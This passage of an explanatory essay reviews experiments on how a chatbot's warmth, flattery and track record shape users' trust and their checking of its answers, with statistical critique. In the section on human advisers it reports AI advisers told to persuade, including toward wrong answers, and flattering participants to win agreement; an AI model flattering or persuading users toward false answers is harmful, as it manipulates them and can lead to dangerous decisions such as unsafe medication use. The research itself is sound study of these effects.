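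The analysis may also have hidden some of warmth's effect on checking. Participants with higher trust in chatbots were much less likely to open ordinary websites, and the analysis adjusted for trust. If warmth reduced checking by raising trust, the adjustment would remove that part of its effect. Checking could also have affected trust, because the researchers measured trust at the end. Participants who had looked up answers and found them wrong would have good reason to report less trust.

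Participants were about as likely to open an ordinary website to check an answer when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. They checked more often if they thought the question was too difficult for the chatbot, but that belief also led them to reject many of its right answers.

### When sources disagree

A search does not always settle a question, and Yazan and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which sources conflict. One was which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. The correct answer was Colombia, but a Wikipedia page ranked Venezuela above it. Another was when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The correct answer was 2009, in France, but many sources give 2000, when Estonia established a legal basis for access without calling it a basic human right.

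The chatbot's wrong answers were the most common misleading answers in search results, so a participant who looked one up could easily find a page that gave the same answer. Many participants said they chose an answer because several sources agreed, but agreement is weak evidence if the sources repeat the same mistake.

This helps explain why people who opened more ordinary websites were not significantly more accurate. People who opened more AI sources, such as other chatbots and AI search summaries, were more accurate overall (*p* = .008). Yazan and colleagues suggest that consulting another AI could be a useful way to check an answer.

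The evidence for that advice is weak. People who generally used more AI sources got more answers right, but they did no better on questions where they used more of them than usual. So the difference may come from the kind of person who consults several AI systems. The link was also significant only when the chatbot was already right, with no clear sign that other AI sources helped participants find the right answer when it was wrong.

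Knowledge about AI seemed to help. Participants who were more familiar with terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model" were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, even though they were not significantly more likely to check. They may have been better at judging what they read. Participants agreed with wrong answers more often and were less accurate when they felt more familiar with a question's topic.

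The questions are closer to disputed facts than to the warfarin question, which a leaflet can answer in a sentence. Checking should help more with the warfarin question, if the person asking does it.

### How much more often people agreed with the warm chatbot

When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with it (log-odds increased by 0.72, *p* = .030; *e*^0.72 ≈ 2.05).

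For a participant who is average on the study's measures and whose first answer from the chatbot was wrong, the log-odds of agreeing with a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot are −0.60, a probability of about 35%. Adding 0.72 raises the log-odds to 0.12, a probability of about 53%. These are the model's estimates for one typical person, not the shares of participants who agreed.

The 95% interval for the effect is wide, running from about 0.07 to 1.37. Warmth could have raised this person's chance of accepting an error from 35% to anywhere between 37% and 68%.

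The effect was almost the same when the chatbot was right.

| Chatbot's answer | Agreement with neutral chatbot | Agreement with warm chatbot | Change in log-odds | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 35% | 53% | 0.72 | .030 |
| Right | 75% | 85% | 0.66 | .057 |

*Estimated probabilities for a typical participant*

One result is just below the .05 cutoff for significance and the other is just above it, but the two effects differ by only 0.06, with a standard error of roughly 0.5. The data therefore provide no evidence that the effect of warmth is specific to wrong answers. The gap in percentage points is larger for wrong answers because the same change in log-odds moves a probability further when it starts near 50% than when it is already high.

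Yazan and colleagues emphasise the result for wrong answers and suggest that warmth sways people who are uncertain because their sources disagree. They did not test whether warmth influenced less confident participants more. The simplest reading of the table is that people accepted somewhat more of whatever the warm chatbot told them, but this is tentative because the effect on agreement was not statistically significant when the researchers analysed right and wrong answers together (*p* = .077).

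On the questions the chatbot got wrong, participants were not detectably less accurate with the warm version (*p* = .35). They could still have agreed with more of its errors, because each question had two other wrong options, and someone who would otherwise have chosen one of those was wrong either way. Across all six questions, the estimated effect of warmth on accuracy was slightly positive but could easily be zero.

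Warmth appears in nine of the paper's statistical models and is significant only in the model of agreement with wrong answers (*p* = .030). The models overlap, so they are not nine independent tests, but a single result at this level still needs replication.

This estimate of 0.72 is adjusted for trust in chatbots too, so it leaves out any effect warmth had on agreement by raising that trust. Because tone may have changed trust, the adjustment can also make the warm and neutral groups less comparable. Comparing unadjusted agreement rates in the two randomly assigned groups would avoid both problems.

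Only seven participants mentioned tone when they explained how they decided whether to trust the chatbot. Three liked its enthusiasm, while four saw it as a drawback, including one who complained that the chatbot was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". The others may have been influenced without noticing, like the students who rated the Belgian instructor's accent, or the tone may not have affected them.

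The experiment also cannot isolate a first impression, because the warm chatbot's tone never changed.

### Making checks cheaper

People should be more willing to check an answer when checking is easier, even if a friendly chatbot has raised their confidence. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants spent an average of 2.1 minutes on a question when they clicked a link and 1.1 minutes when they didn't. An interface that points users to the relevant sentence could save much of that extra minute.

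Several experiments found that better displays save time without reducing accuracy. *PageGuide* (2026) describes a browser extension that shows the evidence for an AI's answer on the web page itself. Among 92 users, it raised accuracy from 65% to 77% and cut the average time from 73 seconds to 67. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people who could explore an AI's reasoning as an interactive diagram judged it correctly 85.6% of the time, versus 73.5% for those who read it as plain text. The diagram group was also about seven seconds faster per question.

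However, speed alone is a poor goal. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three most relevant passages, and a third read an explanation that they were told came from a different AI.

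| What participants could consult | Seconds per judgement | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 91% | 26% |
| Three passages | 33 | 84% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 98% | 60% |

*Acceptance rates calculated from the published averages, assuming that exactly 30% of answers were wrong*

People who checked answers with the AI explanation were the fastest but by far the worst at catching errors. Overall accuracy still ranged only from 81% to 86%, with no significant difference between the groups, because people who read the explanations accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones. They also trusted the original AI more, at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for those who had the article.

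The test was hard on the explanations because the researchers had instructed the model to justify each answer, although it sometimes pointed out an error anyway. An AI that looked for reasons to doubt an answer might do better. The passages also had a drawback, since people who saw them rejected more right answers than people with the full article did.

Links can also raise a user's trust in an answer even if she never opens them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even random ones. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Under the cost rule, a link lowers *C* but may also raise *p*.

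More information about an answer's reliability can lead people to check less. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an AI answer, links and a search panel. Half the answers were wrong. One version of the system showed how uncertain it was about each step in its reasoning.

| | No uncertainty display | Uncertainty for each step |
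|---|---|---|
| Clicked a link | 56% | 32% |
| Searched the web | 34% | 25% |
| Answered correctly | 66% | 65% |

Participants who saw the display checked less but did not agree with the AI significantly more often or report significantly more confidence in its answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display let people judge the answer without looking elsewhere. If a friendly tone reduced checking in the same way, a trust questionnaire would not detect the change. Even without the display, participants accepted about half of the wrong answers, although they had links and a search panel available.

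Records of ordinary use also suggest that a polished result can discourage checking. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* compared conversations in which its chatbot Claude produced an artifact, such as a document or a working app, with those in which it did not. People gave more detailed instructions when they wanted an artifact, but they were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts. The comparison is not an experiment, and people may have checked their documents outside the conversation.

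The easiest way to check an answer is to ask the chatbot whether it is sure. In *The Decision to Verify*, people with more trust in chatbots were more likely to message the experiment's chatbot and less likely to open any other source. Some may have come to trust it because those exchanges went well. But if the user on warfarin checks by asking her chatbot about ibuprofen again, she gets another answer in the same friendly tone from the system that made the mistake.

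## What happens when users learn that an answer was wrong

The user on warfarin may hear from her pharmacist, the day after she takes the tablets, that the chatbot was wrong. That is too late to change what she did about her headache, but it may change whether she believes the chatbot's next answer. The effect of a friendly opening should fade with use if people learn from feedback how reliable a chatbot is, but it could last if they seldom get feedback or if they forgive a chatbot they like.

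### Trust as a running estimate

As in the earlier model of how a first impression fades, suppose that a user's first impression counts for as much as a fixed number of answers, here ten. This time the impression is the start of a running estimate of how often the chatbot is right. A neutral opening leads her to expect 60% accuracy and a warm one 80%. She then adds each new answer whose correctness she learns:

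estimate = (10 × starting expectation + number of right answers) / (10 + *n*)

Here *n* is the number of answers whose correctness she has learned. If the chatbot gets seven of the first ten right, her estimate is 65% after the neutral opening (13/20) and 75% after the warm one (15/20). The gap between the two estimates is:

gap = 0.20 × 10 / (10 + *n*)

| Answers with known results | Estimate after a neutral opening | Estimate after a warm opening | Gap |
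|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| 10 | 65% | 75% | 10 points |
| 30 | 67.5% | 72.5% | 5 points |
| 90 | 69% | 71% | 2 points |

*For a chatbot that is right 70% of the time*

The gap shrinks at the same rate whether the chatbot is good or bad, because it depends only on *n*. Without feedback, the gap stays at 20 points, even after a thousand questions.

In this model, one error does little to undo a good first impression. After a warm opening, it lowers the user's estimate from 80% to about 73%, still well above the 60% she would have started with after a neutral opening. Her estimate drops below 60% only after four errors in a row, when it reaches 57%. That is a fall of 23 points, compared with 17 points, from 60% to 43%, for four errors after a neutral opening. A steeper fall after a friendly start therefore doesn't prove that the user feels let down, because she had more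 trust to lose. Researchers need to report where trust ends up as well as how far it fell.

The model gives right and wrong answers the same weight, but Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people form opinions of an adviser quickly and revise them unevenly, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

The formula also ignores how the user feels about the chatbot. If errors from a friendly chatbot disappoint her so much that she counts each one twice, four errors bring her estimate down to 44%, close to the 43% of a user who had a neutral opening. If she counts each one three times, she ends up trusting the chatbot less than that user does. But if she likes the chatbot enough to excuse its mistakes, the gap will last longer than the formula predicts.

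Finally, this model of trust assumes that the user learns whether each answer was right. If the AI wrongly tells her that she can safely take two ibuprofen tablets, she may take them and notice no bleeding. Unless somebody corrects her, she may count the dangerous answer as right and raise her estimate of the AI's accuracy.

### Five conversations with an adviser

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* is the most direct test of how people respond to an AI system's record. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with the same basic steps:

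1. Participants answered 30 questions with two options each and rated their confidence. One question asked which would be smoother, a billiard ball or a model of the Earth at the same scale.
2. They discussed four of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again after each conversation. The adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group.
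3. In the groups with feedback, participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.
4. In a fifth conversation, the adviser argued against the participant's own answer, whatever that answer was.

The AI adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth, with instructions to be as persuasive as possible. The table shows how many participants adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

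| Experiment | Feedback? | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
| 4, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

The percentages from different experiments are not directly comparable because Jones and colleagues chose the last question in different ways. In Experiments 1 and 2, they chose a question on which the participant had been very unsure, with an average confidence of 21% to 23%. They calculated that about 40% of people that unsure would switch by chance. In Experiment 3, they chose the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. In Experiment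 4, average confidence was 90%, and the adviser was right for about half the participants.

In Experiment 1, which had 123 participants, people learned from feedback, and the adviser that had always been right was clearly more persuasive than the one that had always been wrong. But 61% of participants still accepted the fifth answer from an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row, even though they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

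Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. In Experiment 2, about nine in ten of the 128 participants switched answers, whichever adviser they had. Experiment 3 tested this again with 420 people, randomly assigned to get feedback or not. Among those who got none, 48% gave up a correct answer they had been confident about when the adviser had always been wrong, compared with 38% when it had always been right. This difference could be due to chance, so it does not show that a bad record made the adviser more persuasive.

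Experiment 3 also shows that feedback sensibly moved people's trust to the better adviser, but made them more likely to accept that adviser's eventual mistake. When the adviser had always been right, 67% of participants with feedback accepted its last answer, which was wrong, compared with 38% of those without. When the adviser had always been wrong, 21% with feedback accepted its last wrong answer, compared with 48% without. Averaged over the two advisers, people accepted the wrong answer about as often with feedback (44%) as without it (43%).

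These results allow a rough check on the assumption that a first impression counts as much as ten answers. In the model, people who have seen four right answers and people who have seen four wrong ones differ by 4/14, or 29 percentage points. With feedback, the actual differences were 34 points in Experiment 1 and 46 in Experiment 3. If people switched exactly as often as they expected the adviser to be right, their starting expectations counted as much as about eight answers in Experiment 1, five in Experiment 3, and two for the AI adviser in Experiment 4.

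Switching measures expected accuracy only indirectly, and the wide range of the three figures shows that the calculation is crude. Still, all three are below ten, so a handful of results may be enough to outweigh a first impression when somebody reveals the right answer promptly and clearly.

### Trust that starts high

Participants relied heavily on the AI adviser from the beginning, and their reliance fell only when they saw evidence of errors. Jones and colleagues had expected people to be wary until the adviser had proved itself. In Experiment 4, the AI persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with it in the first conversation, when it had no track record. After four right answers the figure was 90%, which was not a significant increase.

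That comparison probably understates the gain, because the adviser was mostly defending right answers in the first conversation but was right only half the time in the last. Right answers were easier to defend to confident people than wrong ones. When the researchers compared conversations with the same mix of right and wrong answers, a good record raised the AI's success from 74% to 90% (*p* = .041), although they had not planned this test.

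A friendly opening can add less trust when trust is already high. If most people already accept what an ordinary AI adviser tells them, their trust after a neutral opening may start closer to 80% than to 60%. There would then be little difference between the friendly and neutral groups for feedback to remove.

Participants without feedback still noticed some errors. In the early conversations of Experiment 3, which covered questions they felt sure about, the AI persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it defended the right answer and 48% when it defended the wrong one. Yet people who had heard four arguments for wrong answers were no more sceptical in the fifth conversation than people who had heard four for right answers. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable. Similarly, a user might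 notice that a chatbot got the plot of her favourite film wrong and still believe what it says about her medicine.

Participants in these experiments had no financial reason to get the answers right, and they received unusually good feedback. Outside the laboratory, users may learn of an error weeks later, from a source they do not fully trust, or never. The experiments show that feedback can correct trust. Because they varied the adviser's accuracy but not its warmth, they cannot show whether a warm opening would have raised initial trust or slowed the correction.

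### Human advisers and flattery

In Experiment 4, some participants played the adviser, with the same instructions to persuade. Across all five conversations, the AI won agreement 83% of the time and the human advisers 65%. A good record made only the AI more persuasive. Human advisers who had always been right were about as persuasive in the last conversation as those who had been right half the time (51% and 45%).

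Participants noticed how often human advisers had been wrong, but they did not rate the ones with a good record as significantly more reliable. One explanation is that human advisers explained right answers badly. When defending a right answer, they said something false in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. A good record may raise trust more when the adviser's explanations also sound competent, and chatbots easily produce fluent explanations.

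Jones and colleagues also had an AI model label what the advisers did in 3,563 conversations. When a participant disagreed with the AI, the odds that the AI won their agreement were about 2.5 times as high if it had flattered them in its first message. An increase of that size would raise a 50% chance to about 71%.

The flattery result is the closest the experiments come to testing a friendly opening, but the AI chose whom to flatter and may have picked people who already seemed open to persuasion. The analysis adjusted for the length of the participant's opening message and whether it expressed disagreement, but these cannot capture everything about a person's mood. Other sociable behaviour did not show the same link. Personal questions and remarks had no reliable association with success, and acknowledging the participant's point of view was associated with failure. GPT-5 was also still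 very persuasive even though it flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

### Judging an adviser without feedback

Earlier research on advice gives more reason for hope about what people can learn without feedback. In one of Yaniv and Kleinberger's experiments, as Jones and colleagues describe it, people estimated the dates of historical events and saw an adviser's estimates. Someone who knows roughly when the United States adopted its constitution can tell that an adviser who suggests 1450 is not worth listening to.

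In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2019), 46 participants saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and judged which box had more. They then heard the opinion of one of four virtual advisers and could revise their answer. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and the other two 60%. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the others got no feedback on individual answers.

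Over hundreds of judgements, people in both groups let the more accurate advisers influence them more. The researchers found no reliable difference between the groups in how well they told good advisers from bad. People without feedback could do this because agreement contains information about accuracy. If the participant is right with probability *a* and the adviser with probability *b*, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability:

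agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

The participants answered correctly about 71% of the time. They would therefore agree with an 80% accurate adviser on about 63% of judgements, and with a 60% accurate one on about 54%. Because a 20-point difference in accuracy changes agreement by only eight or nine points, people need many judgements to detect it. They can learn faster by giving more weight to cases where they feel sure. An adviser who contradicts something they are certain of is probably wrong, but they learn little from disagreement about a guess.

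This method fails if the user is only guessing between two options. In the formula, *a* is then 50%, so she will agree with every adviser half the time, however good or bad it is. Someone who knows nothing about drug interactions is in roughly this position.

Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments learned little without feedback, partly because they had few clues about which answers were right. The researchers had arranged the first four conversations so that every adviser agreed with the participant exactly twice, which meant that the amount of agreement could not help participants tell the advisers apart. Participants' own confidence was also a poor guide, because 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. In ordinary use, people who know something about a subject may get more clues than these participants did.

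Agreement can mislead people too. In their second experiment, also with 46 people, Pescetelli and Yeung varied how often advisers were right independently of how often they agreed with the participant. One adviser tended to share the participant's mistakes. Participants who received feedback gave higher trust ratings to the more accurate advisers. Those without feedback gave higher ratings to the advisers that agreed with them more often, and accuracy made no detectable difference to their ratings. Accuracy did have a small effect on how far they changed their answers (*p* = .05), so they may have been slightly more sensitive to it than their ratings suggest.

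Training a chatbot to be warm can make it more likely to endorse a user's false beliefs. Suppose a user counts an answer as right whenever the chatbot agrees with her. If a warm chatbot agrees with her 90% of the time and a neutral one 70% of the time, her estimates of their accuracy will remain 20 points apart however long she uses them. She would feel that experience had confirmed her first impression, although she had learned nothing about how accurate either chatbot was.

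### Whether friendliness softens the blow

*Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* (2026) reports the best test of how a chatbot's friendliness affects trust after later errors, an experiment with 132 students at a university in Shanghai. In each of seven rounds, participants had 100 virtual coins and decided how many to invest on the advice of a chatbot named Tobi. A hidden research assistant supplied Tobi's lines. Tobi was casual with some participants and called them "friend", and was formal with the others and called them "master". The investments lost money in the fourth and sixth rounds.

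| Measure | Friend-like | Servant-like | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins invested, round 1 | 76.0 | 65.7 | Yes |
| Coins invested, round 2 | 82.4 | 69.2 | Yes |
| Trust rating after round 1, out of 10 | 7.25 | 7.55 | No |
| Fall in trust rating after the first loss | 1.53 | 2.58 | Yes |
| Overall trust at the end, out of 5 | 3.67 | 3.74 | No |

Participants gave the friend-like chatbot more money in the first round, before they knew how good its advice was. This is rare evidence that a friendly manner can change behaviour at the start, even when trust ratings do not differ. The researchers had predicted that a loss would reduce trust more when the chatbot was friend-like, but trust ratings fell less for that chatbot.

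People's coin investments do not support the idea that friendship with a chatbot protects their trust in it after an error. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they cut their investment after the first loss or in how much it recovered afterwards. The abstract's claim that the friend-like chatbot succeeded in "facilitating trust repair" goes beyond these results.

The study compared a friend with a servant and had no neutral chatbot. Some students may have found it awkward to hear a machine call them "master", which would lower trust in the servant version without friendliness raising trust in the other. Tobi kept the same manner throughout, including when it responded to the losses, so the smaller fall in the friend version's ratings could reflect its friendlier response to failure instead of an earlier impression. An investment loss is also weaker evidence against an adviser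 than a false statement is, because good advice can lose money.

Experiments on human likeness are also relevant, since a human face or voice may make an adviser seem warmer even if the adviser is not especially friendly. *Almost Human* (de Visser et al., 2016) reports three experiments in which a computer, an avatar or a person gave advice that gradually became less reliable. Trust lasted longer for the more human-like advisers, especially when participants were less certain. When the advisers also tried to repair trust in a human-like way, most of the difference between them disappeared.

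A later experiment, *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* (Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl, 2024), found little evidence of the same resilience for any of the advisers it tested. Sixty people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with help from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. As the advisers' accuracy fell in stages from 100% to zero, trust declined at different rates for different advisers. Lucas and colleagues' results were mixed, and their robot's mistakes reduced its influence over Americans only if it had chatted with them first. Overall, the evidence does not support a general rule that people forgive a sociable machine.

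### Who delivers the correction

How people react to an error may depend on how they find out. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, had 120 people talk to Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and said it liked Italian food. Drew then made a false health claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants got a correction from a web page, from Drew itself or from a second chatbot introduced as Dr. Kerry.

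All three corrections reduced belief in the false claim by similar amounts, between 2.6 and 3.0 points on a seven-point scale, but they affected Drew's reputation differently.

| Source of the correction | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 |

*Average ratings out of 7*

Some participants took Drew's correction as a sign of honesty. A few of those who heard about the error from another source grew suspicious of the earlier small talk. One felt that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie", and another thought Drew had seemed credible "probably because he was so pleasant". The running-estimate model leaves out this disappointment, although these are individual remarks and may not be typical.

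Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction did not damage Drew's credibility. Their experiment cannot establish this, because participants rated Drew's trustworthiness only at the end. Trust may have fallen in all three groups, but less when Drew admitted the mistake. The experiment also had no version of Drew without the small talk, so it cannot show whether friendliness made participants more forgiving or more resentful.

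Rapport might help a correction succeed. Among people whom Drew corrected, those who felt they had shared more about themselves changed their belief more (*r* = .38). This link did not appear when the correction came from Dr. Kerry or the web page. The experiment did not vary how much people shared, so more open participants may simply have been more willing to believe Drew's correction, as they might have been to believe the original claim.

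The higher trust that follows a self-correction has a drawback for the user on warfarin, because admitting one error does not make the chatbot's other answers about drugs more accurate. The chatbot still deserves some credit, since one that catches its own mistakes is more useful than one that does not. If the pharmacist corrects the chatbot instead, the user is likely to accept the correction and think less of the chatbot, which is the better outcome in this case.

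### Trust over days and weeks

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who talked with a chatbot about personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. Nobody told them whether the advice was good. Some chatbots used information about the participant from a survey or from earlier conversations, while others had none.

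Participants rated the chatbot's competence and usefulness about 0.14 points higher each day. They also felt closer to it and became more willing to take its advice. This happened with all three versions. Under the running-estimate model, trust should not change without feedback, so familiarity alone may raise trust a little. By contrast, trust stayed flat over 15 days in Ischen and colleagues' recipe study, and reliance did not rise over the five conversations in Jones and colleagues' Experiment 2.

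Part of the rise could have other causes. The topic changed daily, and there was no comparison group because every participant used a chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues analysed only people who completed all five days, which excludes the tenth or so who dropped out. However, the people who stayed changed their ratings over time, so dropouts cannot explain the whole pattern.

Personalisation, one way for a chatbot to seem attentive, did not make participants in this study feel closer to the chatbot. After the fifth day, they considered an AI's suggestions for new uses of a household object, some of them impossible. Participants who had used a personalised chatbot accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others did.

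Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026) examine a longer period of ordinary use in *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*. In 2024, they asked 27 young adults in Sweden and Norway to use My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, for four weeks and surveyed them three times. Participants' trust changed in different ways. Some became more comfortable with the chatbot, while others grew more critical as they noticed its errors, its advertising or how little it revealed about their data. None reported a strong bond with it.

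Participants who thought of My AI as a social companion were more tolerant of imprecise answers than those who used it like a search engine. Friendliness might therefore lead users to excuse errors by lowering their standards, without making them believe the chatbot is accurate. But participants chose how to see the chatbot, and more forgiving people may have been more inclined to treat it as a companion. Its friendliness also put some participants off. One compared it to "a system to stroke one's ego", and those who reacted this way often trusted the chatbot less.

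Many participants would not rely on My AI for facts they could not verify, but several followed its suggestions when little was at stake. One cooked a carbonara from its instructions and was delighted with it. He could tell within the hour whether the recipe worked, but the meal gave him no way to judge the chatbot's answers on other subjects.
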